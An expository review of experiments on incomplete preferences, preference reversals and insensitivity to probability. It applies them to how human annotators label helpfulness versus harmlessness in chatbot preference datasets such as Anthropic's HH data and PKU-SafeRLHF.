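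Every outcome in these gambles was an amount of money, so the experiment didn't compare outcomes of different kinds and can't show whether two different values share a scale. It shows that people can distinguish having no ranking from finding two options equal, and that forcing them to choose makes their answers less coherent. Of the forced choices, 4.0% broke transitivity, compared with 1.7% of the clear preferences that people stated when they had all four answers. The 39% figure probably wouldn't hold for other tasks, because in the earlier experiments that Nielsen and Rigotti review, the share of people who expressed some indecision ranged from about 10% to 87%, depending on the method.

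### Goods of different kinds

Some experiments used goods instead of gambles. In *When conflict induces the expression of incomplete preferences* (2012), Deparis, Mousseau and colleagues let participants state that two options were incomparable, and linked these statements to conflict between the criteria. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues had people choose between headsets. One group had to choose, while the other could pay a small cost to postpone the decision until the end of the experiment. In the second group, 35% of people postponed at least one choice, and the choices made were more consistent than those in the first group.

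An indifferent person has no reason to pay for a delay, but cannot report indifference if they may pick only one item. Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, solved this by letting people pick several. At a laboratory in St Andrews, 282 participants chose among six bundles, each containing two £10 gift cards. The cards were for supermarkets, coffee shops, a bookshop and restaurants. Everyone saw 50 menus of two, three or four bundles and ticked as many bundles as they liked. Half of the participants could also answer "I'm not choosing now".

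Each participant started with £2.40. At the end, the experimenter drew one of their menus at random and they made a final choice from it. They kept the full £2.40 if they chose a bundle they had ticked before, but only £1.20 if they chose another. Those who had postponed that menu kept £2.10. Those who had ticked everything kept the full sum and received a random bundle.

Suppose that bundle W is worse than both X and Y, and bundle Z is better than both. Suppose also that a person ticks only bundles at least as good as everything else on the menu, and postpones if there are none. The answers then depend on how the person ranks X and Y:

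| Menu | Prefers X to Y | Finds X and Y equally good | Cannot rank X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y | ticks X | ticks both | postpones |
| X, Y, W | ticks X | ticks both | postpones |
| X, Y, Z | ticks Z | ticks Z | ticks Z |

A participant who is not allowed to postpone the choice and cannot rank X and Y may tick both, just as an indifferent person would. Adding a third bundle that is better than Y can distinguish the two. If the participant who cannot rank X and Y does not consider the third bundle better than X, they keep X and drop Y. An indifferent person drops both, because anything better than Y is also better than X.

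Gerasimou excluded nine people who always postponed or always ticked everything. For each of the other 273, a program searched for the preferences that best matched all 50 decisions. For 151 people, the best match missed no more than about five decisions. Those preferences were complete for 91 of them and incomplete for 60. For simulated participants who answered at random, the best match always missed at least about 14 decisions. Of the 135 people who could postpone, the rule in the table was the best fit for 37. Thirty of those 37 treated some bundles as equal and could not rank others.

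Only 4% of the forced group made choices that were perfectly consistent with a complete ranking, compared with 13% of those who could postpone, not counting the menus they postponed. Perfect consistency is rare in other tasks too, so its absence doesn't prove that a person lacks a ranking. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) found perfect consistency in 20 of 154 people who repeatedly divided money among three assets.

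The gift-card results also shifted during the experiment. Among the 74 people who could postpone and whose choices fitted one of the models, only 15 fitted the same model in both halves. Another 17 fitted a model of incomplete preferences in the first half and one of complete preferences in the second. Gerasimou suggests that some people learned what they liked as they went along.

Of the experiments with real rewards described here, this one comes closest to comparing outcomes of different kinds, since a bookshop card and a supermarket card buy different things. But every bundle had a face value of £20, so participants could use money as a common measure if they wanted one, and no choice could harm anybody.

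### Leaving the choice to chance

Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, object that Nielsen and Rigotti's payments don't guarantee that it is in a participant's interest to answer honestly. They add that a participant who would rather randomise than take either gamble could not teach the algorithm to randomise. In their own experiment, 218 students in Toronto bet in each of 12 rounds on which of two shapes was larger, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. The students could bet on either shape themselves or set the odds for a random draw that would place the bet for them.

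The students also compared each bet with lotteries that had a known chance of winning the same prize. They could name an exact chance at which they would switch from the bet to the lottery, or a range of chances for which they would accept either. One randomly selected answer determined whether they won.

Someone may randomise because they think each shape is equally likely to be larger, in which case they should value each bet at exactly 50%. Someone who dislikes unknown odds may randomise as a hedge, because choosing a bet by flipping a fair coin gives them a 50% chance of winning whichever shape is larger. The remaining possibility is that the person can't rank the bets. To identify such people, Halevy and colleagues worked out which answers a person with complete preferences would never give, even if they liked to hedge.

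For example, suppose a student gives a range of 45% to 55% for both bets and randomises evenly between them. The range implies that they like an even mix of the left bet and a 54% lottery at least as much as the 54% lottery alone, and likewise for the right bet. An even combination of those two mixes wins 52% of the time, whichever shape is larger. Under the usual assumptions about hedging, the student should like this combination at least as much as the 54% lottery, even though it gives a lower chance of the same prize. The researchers' own test uses weaker assumptions, so it rejects complete preferences less readily.

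Students randomised in 63% of rounds. Indifference could explain 32% of those cases and hedging another 38%. The other 30% fitted neither explanation, and the researchers treat that figure as a lower bound on incompleteness. But Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, ran a different experiment to separate the reasons people mix options, and attributes most mixing to randomness in choice itself and only a small share to incomplete preferences.

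The Toronto experiment included a pair of squares and a pair of rectangles with nearly identical areas. Students had to judge one side length for a square and two for a rectangle. They bet correctly 58% of the time for the squares and 55% for the rectangles. But they valued both bets at exactly 50% in half of the rounds with squares and in only 18% of the rounds with rectangles. Answers that neither indifference nor hedging could explain rose from 19% with squares to 28% with rectangles. The second side length made students less able to rank the bets, although it hardly changed how often they were right.

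Even so, area is an exact common measure for height and width, and the prize was always the same amount of money. The students lacked a firm belief about the shapes. The nearest counterpart in the medicine pair is an annotator who doesn't know how many of the people who ask about a dangerous dose intend to take one.

### Small improvements

The direct test of a coarse judgement is to improve one of two unlike options slightly and see whether the verdict changes. In *Hard cases of comparison*, Messerli and Reuter (2016) did this with imagined choices, such as whether to pursue a successful career as a lawyer or as an artist. They then added two extra holidays to the legal career. In their easy case, the choice is between two equally appealing law firms, and the same two holidays should decide it.

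Messerli and Reuter report that in hard cases a significant majority of participants judged that the two holidays improve the legal career, but that neither version of it is better or worse than the artistic one, as the small-improvement argument describes. Because the careers differ in kind, this is direct evidence of coarse judgements about such outcomes. However, the choices had no consequences, and participants judging a whole working life may ignore two holidays.

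Messerli and Reuter also asked whether the careers were strictly incomparable or only roughly equal. They reasoned that if the careers were incomparable, anyone who switched to the law when offered more holidays would do so only for the holidays, so people who cared more about holidays should need fewer of them. From this test, they concluded that some hard cases are better described as rough equality or parity. However, rough equality can lead to the same prediction, which weakens the test. If each extra holiday adds more to the legal career for people who love holidays, they should need fewer before they prefer that career.

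### Choosing and matching

People also trade off unlike things differently depending on how they are asked. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, describe a 1988 study by the psychologist Amos Tversky and colleagues about two imaginary programmes for a polluted beach. One would clean it completely for $750,000 a year, and the other partly for $250,000. When 104 people chose between them, 48% picked the full clean-up.

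Another 170 people did a *matching* task. They saw the result and cost of one programme but only one of those figures for the other, and filled in the missing figure that would make the two equally good. The researchers used each answer to infer which of the original programmes that person should prefer, and only 12% favoured the full clean-up.

Suppose a participant sees the full clean-up priced at $750,000 and writes that the partial one would be equally good at $500,000. Finishing the job is then worth $250,000 a year to them. It costs $500,000 more at the original prices, so they should prefer the partial clean-up. Someone who chooses the full clean-up treats finishing the job as worth at least $500,000. If the two groups of participants were alike, at least 36 people in 100 would favour the full clean-up when choosing and the partial one when matching. In Bradley–Terry terms, the two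 programmes are almost level in the choices, with a gap of 0.08, but the partial clean-up is 2 points ahead in the matching answers.

Tversky and colleagues had predicted this difference. Their *prominence hypothesis* holds that the more important attribute, here pollution, carries more weight when people choose than when they match, plausibly because people can choose by deciding which attribute matters more, but to match they have to decide how much more it matters.

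Cailloux and Destercke report similar effects with lotteries. They add that researchers, including some sceptics who had first blamed the design of the experiments, now agree that such preference reversals exist. That agreement is about reversals in general, not the beach result, and researchers still debate what causes them. Cailloux and Destercke treat reversals as evidence of incomplete preferences, arguing that a settled preference would not change with the method of asking. But a person might also have a complete ranking that one of the two methods distorts.

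### Annotators who must choose

None of these participants labelled chatbot answers, so any conclusion about annotators is an inference. Some annotators who must choose between answers like A and B in the medicine pair probably cannot rank them, and their labels are probably less consistent as a result. The experiments don't show how many annotators this affects. People left about 3% of simple money gambles unranked and paid to postpone 12% of choices between two gift-card bundles, but neither task involved weighing a benefit to one person against a harm to another.

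Practice may make annotators more consistent, as it seems to have done for some people in the gift-card experiment. The annotators could have worked out how much each attribute matters to them, but they could equally have adopted a rule such as "pick the safer answer", and consistent labels alone would not show which.

If the prominence hypothesis applies to annotators, labels on difficult pairs may also lean in one direction. Instructions that stress safety could make harmlessness the prominent attribute, and annotators would then choose the cautious answer B more often than their own trade-offs support. To check this, a developer could ask one group to choose between A and B, and ask a second group what share of askers would have to intend an overdose for the two answers to be equally good. Someone who says one in 1,000 but believes the true share is one in 100,000 should prefer A. If most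 of the second group's answers implied a preference for A while most of the first group chose B, the reward model's higher score for B would depend partly on the developer's decision to ask for choices.

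## Whether people weigh probabilities when outcomes differ in kind

An annotator comparing the two painkiller answers has to judge a harm that may never happen, because most people who ask about a dangerous dose don't intend to take one. In the standard account, which goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738, people multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add the results and choose the option with the highest total. A harm that becomes ten times as likely should then count ten times as much.

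Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) found large departures from this account in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. In one experiment, they asked people how much they would pay to avoid a risk. The median price was $18 to avoid a 99% chance of losing $20, and $1 to avoid a 1% chance (von Helversen, Coppin and Scheibehenne, 2020, *Money does not stink*). For a mild electric shock, the median was $10 to avoid a 99% chance and $7 to avoid a 1% chance. On the standard account, someone who would pay $10 to avoid an almost certain shock should pay about 10 cents to avoid a 1% chance of one.

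### The affect gap

Rottenstreich and Hsee's explanation was that shocks arouse stronger feelings than small sums of money do. Psychologists call outcomes that arouse strong feelings *affect-rich*. Under this explanation, people care a great deal about whether an affect-rich outcome is possible at all, but much less about whether its chance is 10% or 60%.

Suter, Pachur and colleagues (2015), in *The Neural Basis of Risky Choice with Affective Outcomes*, asked 23 people in Oslo how much extra they would pay for a drug that spared them a week of fatigue, insomnia, depression or memory problems. The participants then lay in a brain scanner and chose between pairs of equally effective drugs, each with some chance of a side effect. They also chose between pairs of lotteries in which the researchers had replaced each side effect with the amount that person would pay to avoid it, so that the two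 sets of choices were comparable. Nobody took a drug or lost money.

Suppose a participant would pay $18 to avoid insomnia and $50 to avoid depression. In one question, the participant chooses between a drug with a 15% chance of causing insomnia and a drug with a 5% chance of causing depression. In the matching question, the choice is between a 15% chance of losing $18 and a 5% chance of losing $50. The expected losses are $2.70 and $2.50, so on the standard account the second option is slightly better in both questions.

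Participants reversed their choice between matching questions 46% of the time, close to the 50% that coin tosses would produce. They chose the option with the better expected value more often when the choice involved money than when it involved drugs. The odds were 2.05 times as high with money, so someone who chose that option 50% of the time with drugs would choose it 67% of the time with money.

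To find out why, the researchers fitted a standard model called cumulative prospect theory, which replaces each probability p with a decision weight:

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

The parameter γ measures sensitivity to probability. If γ and δ are both 1, the weight equals the probability. If γ is 0, every probability short of certainty and above zero gets the same weight. A higher δ raises all the weights, which for losses means more aversion to risk. The average γ was 0.77 for money and 0.43 for side effects, and the average δ was 0.99 and 2.47. Those averages give the following weights:

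| Stated chance | Weight when losing money | Weight when suffering a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| 15% | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 95% | 0.91 | 0.90 |

When the chance rises from 5% to 95%, the weight grows almost tenfold for money but only a little more than twofold for side effects. In the insomnia example, under the full model, the likelier loss and the larger loss are almost equally bad (1.70 and 1.62), but the chance of depression is much worse than the chance of insomnia (9.0 against 5.3). Individuals varied widely. Nineteen of the 23 were less sensitive to probability with side effects than with money, and six of them hardly responded to the probability of side effects.

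Some people may use a simpler rule that ignores probability. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, compared the standard account with a rule that picks the drug with the milder side effect, however likely it is. Among 40 students in Basel, the rule was the best fit for 5% when they chose between sums of money and for 45% when they chose between side effects. Among another 96 people, the figures were 21% and 76%. A similar rule for good outcomes, which picks the option with the best possible prize, fitted 4% of a third group when they chose between sums of money and 39% when they chose between hotel extras such as a sea view.

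The researchers hid the outcomes and probabilities behind boxes that the group of 96 had to click to open. When the outcomes were money, people opened outcome boxes about 5.5 times per question and probability boxes about as often. For side effects, they opened outcome boxes 4.5 times and probability boxes 4.0 times. On average they still looked up the probabilities of side effects, so the rule describes their choices better than it describes what they read.

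The gap also appears in older people, who make many of the most serious medical decisions. *Medical Versus Financial Risky Decision Making in Older and Younger Adults* (Frank and Pachur, 2023) compared 100 people aged 65 to 80 with 100 aged 18 to 29. When the outcomes were side effects instead of money, the odds of a risk-averse choice were 1.52 times as high and the odds of a poor-quality choice 2.13 times as high. Someone who chose badly 30% of the time with money would choose badly about 48% of the time with side effects. The two age groups did not differ.

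### Other explanations

These comparisons depend on the prices people put on side effects. Pachur and colleagues' participants said that each of the 12 side effects would upset them more than losing the sum they had named as its equivalent. Underpricing all the side effects in the same proportion should not change their choices between drugs, which depend only on how bad one side effect is relative to another. But a student who finds depression ten times as bad as insomnia may not be able to offer ten times as much to avoid it. That student could sensibly avoid even a small probability of depression, yet would seem to be neglecting probability. Pachur and colleagues got very similar results when they repeated the analysis with ratings of how upset people would be. That counts against this explanation, though a scale from 1 to 10 also leaves little room to record that one thing is ten times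 as bad as another.

Another possibility is that the pattern has little to do with feeling and arises because it is easy to multiply $50 by 5%, but not depression by 5%. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, attribute the whole pattern to this difference between money and everything else. Pachur and colleagues reply that people were less sensitive to the probability of upsetting side effects than of mild ones, even though the questions described both in words. However, one experiment with real vouchers, which von Helversen and colleagues review, is evidence against the role of feeling. At high stakes, choices about vouchers for a discount supermarket differed most from choices about money, even though these vouchers aroused less feeling than those for leisure activities.

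The two explanations lead to different predictions about annotators. If feeling makes people insensitive to probability, annotators should be least sensitive to the probability of frightening harms, such as an overdose. If the lack of numbers is the cause, they should be just as insensitive to the probability of a dull harm, such as a wasted afternoon.

Most of this research used imaginary outcomes, but von Helversen and colleagues used real ones. Students in Geneva smelled eight unpleasant odours, including old socks and sulphur, and said what they would pay to avoid smelling each again for a minute. They then chose between gambles with odours and matching gambles with money, knowing that one decision would count. The 48 students whose choices the researchers analysed were less sensitive to probability with odours than with money. Earlier experiments with real outcomes had mixed results.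 Four found reduced sensitivity, the voucher experiment found the opposite, and two found no difference. Two more used real electric shocks but had no comparison group with money, and they produced probability weights much like those usually found for money.

Most of these experiments also don't mix two kinds of outcome in one choice. People choose between two side effects or between two sums of money, and the researchers compare the two sets of answers. An annotator, by contrast, has to weigh help for one person against harm to another within the same pair.

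One of Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiments did mix outcomes of different kinds, asking 40 people to choose between a kiss from their favourite film star and $50. When both prizes were certain, 35% chose the kiss, and when both had a 1% chance, 70% did. On the standard account the two shares should be the same, because cutting both chances to 1% reduces both values in the same proportion. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), a project that repeated published experiments on a large scale, put the question to 7,218 people. It found a small difference in the opposite direction, with 51% choosing the kiss when the prizes were certain and 47% when they were unlikely. The replication did not cover the electric shocks or directly test side effects, but it removes the best evidence that the affect gap carries over to choices between outcomes of different kinds.

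### Choosing and pricing a risk

People can also seem more or less cautious depending on how researchers ask. In experiments that began with Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic in 1971, participants consider two bets, one with a high chance of a moderate prize and the other with a low chance of a large prize. Many choose the first but put a higher price on the second. The usual conclusion is that people are more averse to risk when they choose than when they set a price.

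O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, point out that noise alone could produce this pattern. Suppose everyone prefers the safer bet but makes more mistakes when setting prices than when choosing. Then 90% might choose the safer bet and only 60% might price it higher, although nobody's preference has changed. Under the weakest of their assumptions about noise, a stable preference requires only that each person favours the same bet more than half the time by both methods.

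The researchers applied this reasoning to 323 experiments from the earlier literature and 424 from two recent papers. In about 70% to 80% of them, people favoured the safer option more often when choosing. But even under the strictest assumptions about noise, only 20% of the earlier experiments and 12% of the recent ones were statistically incompatible with stable preferences.

The second set recorded choices and prices from the same people, which allowed a more powerful test. O'Donoghue and colleagues divided the data into 84 groups and, assuming that preferences and errors follow normal distributions, rejected the hypothesis of stable preferences in about 80% of them. The method of asking therefore seems to affect people's preferences, but not in a consistent direction. Choosing made people more cautious in about half of the groups, and pricing did in the other half. People tended to be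 more cautious in choosing when they compared a sure sum with a lottery that had two possible results, and more cautious in pricing when the lottery had three.

Other research also finds extra caution in prices, with people sometimes offering less for a gamble than its worst possible prize is worth. Moon and Nelson (2015), in *The Uncertain Value of Uncertainty*, challenge the idea that this shows a strong dislike of risk, because across seven studies the dislike appeared when they asked open-ended questions about price.

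These results give no general reason to expect preference labels, which are choices, to exaggerate caution about risk. The results also weaken the evidence from the polluted-beach study, where people favoured the full clean-up far more often when choosing than when matching. Both sets of answers could come from people who all slightly preferred the partial clean-up, if their choices were almost as random as coin tosses and their matching answers were much more reliable.

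### A gamble with no preferred outcome

Someone who weighs probabilities perfectly can still face a problem if their preferences are incomplete. The philosopher Harvey Lederman describes it in *Of marbles and matchsticks* (2023). Mira owns five marbles and five matchsticks and would like more of both. She values each extra marble as much as the last, and the same is true of matchsticks. She neither likes nor dislikes risk for its own sake. But she can't rank some trades against keeping what she has, such as gaining four matchsticks for two marbles, written (4, −2), or gaining four marbles for two matchsticks, written (−2, 4).

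Now somebody offers Mira a coin toss that gives her the first trade on heads and the second on tails. Lederman calls this the Hard Game. On average she gains one matchstick and one marble, which she would gladly take as a gift, so it seems that she should play. But however the coin lands, she will end up with a trade that she doesn't prefer to what she had.

The second argument relies on a principle that Lederman calls *Negative Dominance*, under which someone who prefers one lottery to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), Lederman remarks that a consumer "will not take the lottery home with them", only one of its outcomes. The principle is hard to deny when preferences are complete. If Mira could rank everything and preferred neither trade to what she had, each trade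 would be at best as good as what she had, and a coin toss between them could not be better than that.

Mira could simply refuse to average across marbles and matchsticks. However, a much more widely accepted principle, *Independence*, leads to the same result. It holds that if you mix two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportions, you don't change which of the two a person prefers. The kiss experiment tested one case of this, since a 1% chance of a prize is a mixture of the prize with a 99% chance of nothing. Lederman's argument has four steps:

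1. A coin toss to win or lose four matchsticks is exactly as good for Mira as keeping what she has, because she values matchsticks evenly and is neutral about risk. The same is true of a toss for four marbles.
2. By Independence, a game that picks one of those tosses at random is also exactly as good as keeping what she has. Its four equally likely results are (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4).
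3. Add four marbles to the second result and four matchsticks to the last. The results are now (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4) and (4, −4). Mira must prefer this improved game to keeping what she has.
4. The results (−4, 4) and (0, 4) differ only in matchsticks, so an even chance of either is as good as their average, (−2, 4). In the same way, (4, 0) and (4, −4) average (4, −2). By Independence, Mira can replace each pair with its average, which turns the improved game into the Hard Game.

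Mira must therefore prefer the Hard Game, which contradicts Negative Dominance. The argument involves no direct averaging across marbles and matchsticks. It also doesn't require every trade between them to be unrankable, since Mira would happily give up one matchstick for 100 marbles.

One response is to give up Negative Dominance and represent Mira by a set of exchange rates, so that she prefers an option only if it is better at every rate in the set. If a matchstick is worth m and a marble 1 − m, where m can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, then the first trade is worth 6m − 2 and the second 4 − 6m. Each could be worth anything from −0.8 to 2.8, so she doesn't prefer either trade to nothing. But their average is 1 whatever m is, so she prefers the Hard Game.

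This response is persuasive if Mira has an exchange rate but doesn't know what it is. She can then be sure the game is worth playing, because it is worth playing at every rate she might have. If she has no exchange rate at all, it is less clear why agreement among possible rates should affect her preference. Lederman also develops a theory that keeps Negative Dominance and gives up Independence, but has doubts about both responses. The remaining option is to hold that rational preferences must be complete. These arguments are about what it is rational to prefer and don't show what people would do if offered the game.

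People who can rank everything face a related problem. *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (Ke and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes two ways to evaluate a gamble. A person can combine the attributes of each possible outcome and then average over chance, or average each attribute over chance and then combine the averages. Suppose Mira judged any trade by the smaller of its two numbers. If she combines first, both results of the Hard Game score −2 and she refuses to play. If she averages first, the game becomes (1, 1), which scores 1, and she plays. Ke and Zhang consider both orders reasonable and say both are used, for instance by policymakers who care about unequal outcomes and those who care about unequal opportunities.

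The order could matter for chatbot answers too. Suppose a developer rewrites an answer so that it becomes much more helpful but somewhat less safe for half of its readers, and much safer but somewhat less helpful for the other half. Two annotators could agree about every reader and still give different labels. An annotator who pictures the readers one at a time, and cannot rank the two versions for either half, has no reason to prefer the new one. An annotator who thinks about readers as a group sees that the new version is more helpful and safer on average.

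### Judging results and judging prospects

A preference label can record a judgement of what an answer led to or of what it might lead to. In the 2017 robot and Atari experiments, contractors watched what had happened and judged the result. A parent who follows a chatbot's advice about an overdose and rates the conversation the next day also judges a result. An annotator with just the text of the two painkiller answers can only imagine the grateful parent and the person planning an overdose. An annotator who considers what such readers might do is judging possible outcomes, and only this kind of judgement requires weighing probabilities.

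People who rate an answer after seeing its results don't need to weigh probabilities, because more frequent harms should appear in more ratings. This works only if the people an answer harms later rate it, and someone who has taken an overdose may not be able to. It also leaves open how much a few ratings from people who were harmed could change a reward model's score.

Annotators may also follow a rule instead of judging results or prospects. For example, an annotator might read the instructions as forbidding answers that state dangerous doses, and choose answer B because answer A states one. The label would be the same whether one asker in a million intended harm or one in ten. This insensitivity to risk would come from the rule, not from a failure to weigh probabilities.

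The affect gap may not apply even to annotators who do judge prospects. In the drug experiments, participants were given the probabilities and imagined suffering the side effects themselves. An annotator usually has to guess how likely the harm is, and the harm would happen to a stranger. If labels don't change when the risk does, the annotator may have given the probability too little weight or may not have noticed that it changed.

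No published experiment appears to have varied the chance of harm in otherwise identical pairs of answers and checked whether annotators' labels changed, so it is unknown whether annotators are insensitive to probability. A direct test would show different groups the same two painkiller answers and tell each group that a different share of askers intend to overdose. It would also have to vary the share who are parents in an emergency, since the benefit of answer A is uncertain too. The test would need about 1,500 labels per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 60% to 65% in the share choosing answer B.

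## How annotators label answers when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

Annotators can judge which of two answers is more helpful, which is less harmful, or which is better overall. Only the overall question requires them to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. Annotators answered different questions for the main public datasets, so the datasets differ in how much we can learn about trade-offs from their labels.

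Two annotators may label the same pair differently for three reasons. The difference may be *noise*, if one of them misread an answer or clicked carelessly and would correct the label on a second look. It may be *disagreement between people*, if both have settled views but weigh the attributes differently or understand a word like "helpful" differently. Or it may be *difficulty within one person*, if an annotator has no settled view of the pair and might label it differently on another day. A developer would want to respond differently to each, because more labels per pair would average out noise but wouldn't settle whose view should count or help an annotator who can't decide.

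### Two tasks at Anthropic

In the best-known early dataset, annotators judged helpfulness and harmfulness in separate tasks, so they never had to trade one off against the other. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected the data from paid online workers for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In the helpfulness task, workers asked a chatbot for help with anything that could be done in text, and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two answers. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke the chatbot into bad behaviour and chose the more *harmful* answer. The first batch contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons.

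Of the two painkiller answers, A gives the dangerous dose and B advises ringing a pharmacist. Workers would probably click on A in both tasks, which makes A the preferred answer in the helpfulness data and the rejected answer in the red-teaming data. These labels conflict only once a developer trains one model on both, and no worker has considered whether A's usefulness outweighs its danger.

The tasks overlapped a little. In the detailed instructions for the helpfulness task, Bai and colleagues wrote that the chatbot should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests, so a worker who was suspicious of the person asking about painkillers might have chosen B. Red-teamers could count factual mistakes as harm. Otherwise, the researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

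Workers also marked how strongly they preferred an answer, and were instructed to click near the middle of the scale if the two were equally good or bad. Bai and colleagues then discarded every comparison with the weakest available preference and weighted the rest equally. This step probably removed many of the hardest cases, because workers who couldn't decide between two answers would probably have clicked near the middle too.

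Workers were told to pick the more harmful answer because an earlier version of the red-teaming task had confused some of them. It asked them to provoke harmful answers and then choose the *least* harmful one, and some entered the wrong label, so the task's design added noise to the data. The reversed instruction let workers keep steering a conversation toward more harmful answers, but Bai and colleagues came to regret it. The labels trained the model on what to avoid and provided little information about how to reply thoughtfully to a harmful request.

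Anthropic's researchers later labelled about 320 of the comparisons and agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor, since chance would give 50%. They also had workers review each other's conversations, but stopped using agreement as a measure of quality because workers who raised difficult topics tended to get lower scores. So some of the low agreement came from hard choices rather than careless workers.

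### An audit of the "harmless" answers

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, checked what these labels had taught models to prefer. They read 4,200 answers that count as the preferred, "harmless" choice in the red-teaming data and sorted them by hand:

| Type of preferred answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: declines for safety reasons, or explains why the request is harmful | 11.8% |
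| Unhelpful: is nonsense, repeats the request or fails to understand it | 44.5% |
| Harmful: does what the red-teamer wanted, or expresses harmful opinions | 43.7% |

These figures don't mean that the workers made mistakes. An answer that gives a burglar one tip is less harmful than an answer that gives ten, and a worker who marks the second as worse isn't endorsing the first. The label doesn't show whether either answer is any good. Chehbouni and colleagues call this an "illusion of choice".

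The labels also don't record how serious a harm was. The red-teamers' prompts ranged from a question about what to write in alphabet soup to requests about violent crime, but each comparison counts the same in training.

The audit also shows why researchers can't use this dataset to work out how much helpfulness people would trade for harmlessness. They would need both judgements about the same answers, but in Chehbouni and colleagues' automatic topic analysis, the only topic the two halves shared was talk between the worker and the chatbot about the conversation itself. The helpfulness half was about subjects such as cooking, history and holidays, and the red-teaming half about subjects such as digital piracy, relationships and alcohol.

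### Agreement on single and separate labels

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University (2023) had annotators check each answer against 14 categories of harm and mark it safe or unsafe. The annotators then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In one example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. The answer that complies in well-organised detail ranks higher for helpfulness, while the refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. The team trained a separate model on each set of labels.

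For comparison, Dai and colleagues also collected single labels for answers from their first round of training. Annotators agreed with each other less often on these:

| Question | Agreement between annotators | Share siding with the majority, if all pairs were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| Which is more helpful? | 69.0% | 81% |
| Which is less harmful? | 66.5% | 79% |
| Which is better overall? | 61.7% | 74% |

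The last column is a rough conversion that assumes there are no ties and that the same share p of annotators sides with the majority on every pair. Two annotators picked at random then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)².

The researchers also inspected 10% of the labels. They approved at least 90% of the separate labels but fewer than 80% of the single ones. The 90% figure may not reflect the quality of the annotators' first attempts, because the researchers could reject any batch that fell below that level.

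Unclear instructions could explain part of the gap. Annotators at first had trouble judging what the researchers call "artificially decoupled" attributes, so the team wrote guides with examples for each one. Annotators can learn from such a guide to tell helpfulness from harmlessness without learning how much each should count in an overall verdict, and they will weigh the two differently if they have to make up their own rule.

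Even with perfect instructions, annotators would probably agree less when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, because the answers' advantages partly cancel out. Suppose A leads B by 2 points on helpfulness, B leads A by 1.5 on harmlessness, and every annotator adds the two scores. A then leads by only 0.5 overall. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 88% of annotators will call A more helpful, 82% will call B less harmful and 62% will choose A overall. Two annotators will agree 79% of the time on helpfulness, 70% on harmlessness and 53% overall. Although they all use the same weights, they agree less on the overall question because the answers are closer, so small errors more often change the verdict.

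Two different groups would also agree 53% of the time on the overall question. In one, 62% of annotators always put helpfulness first, 38% always put harmlessness first, and nobody makes a mistake. In the other, no annotator can rank the pair, and each picks A with 62% probability. The lower agreement on single labels could therefore reflect noise, disagreement between annotators, or individual annotators' difficulty in ranking the pair.

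It would help to report Dai and colleagues' average agreement separately for pairs where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict and pairs where one answer is better on both. If agreement fell only where the two conflict, the cause would involve weighing one against the other. If it fell just as much on the other pairs, a vague question would be the more likely cause.

### What would tell the explanations apart

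Agreement rates compare different people who each see a pair once. To separate the explanations, researchers need other kinds of data, and each explanation leads to different expectations:

| What researchers do | Noise | Disagreement between people | Difficulty within one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same person again later | Some labels change | Labels stay the same | Many labels change |
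| Change the context, such as the previous prompt | No consistent effect | Little effect | Labels shift towards whatever the context brings to mind |
| Offer an "I can't choose" button | Few people press it | Few people press it | Many people press it |
| Slightly improve one answer | More people choose it | Few people switch | Hardly anyone's choice becomes easier |

Repeating the question is the best way to detect disagreement between people, since disagreement is the only explanation under which each person's labels stay the same. It is less useful for separating noise from difficulty, since both make people change their labels. The other three rows help separate those two.

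### Which attribute an overall label follows

The Peking University group's next dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), contains 166,800 comparisons of answers from versions of the Llama language model. The same pairs have a single overall label and separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Researchers can therefore select the pairs in which one answer is more helpful and the other less harmful, and count how often the overall label favors the more helpful answer and how often the less harmful one.

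Annotators also gave each unsafe answer one of three severity levels. Minor harm is slight and needs no outside help. Moderate harm can include one person's death. Severe harm affects whole groups and requires a national or international response. The painkiller figures in answer A would probably count as moderate, since they could help one person die. Researchers can use these levels to check whether overall labels favour the safer answer more often as the harm gets worse. The definitions cover how bad a harm is and how many people it affects, but not how likely it is.

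Agreement was much higher than in the 2023 study. The annotators' labels matched the researchers' 83.8% of the time, and rates between the various groups of people who checked the data ranged from 84% to 88%. Three features of the process could have raised these figures without making anybody's preferences clearer:

- Annotators saw a suggested label and an analysis from GPT-4 before deciding. Two people who both follow the suggestion will agree, even if neither has a view.
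- GPT-4 also made the first quality check, and the team sent back batches in which fewer than 80% of the sampled labels passed.
- Annotators could withdraw a pair that depended only on personal taste or required expert knowledge, which removed some of the likeliest disagreements.

The high agreement therefore can't show that people found the trade-offs easy. The overall labels are also a less certain guide to how people weigh the attributes, because they may partly reflect GPT-4's weighting.

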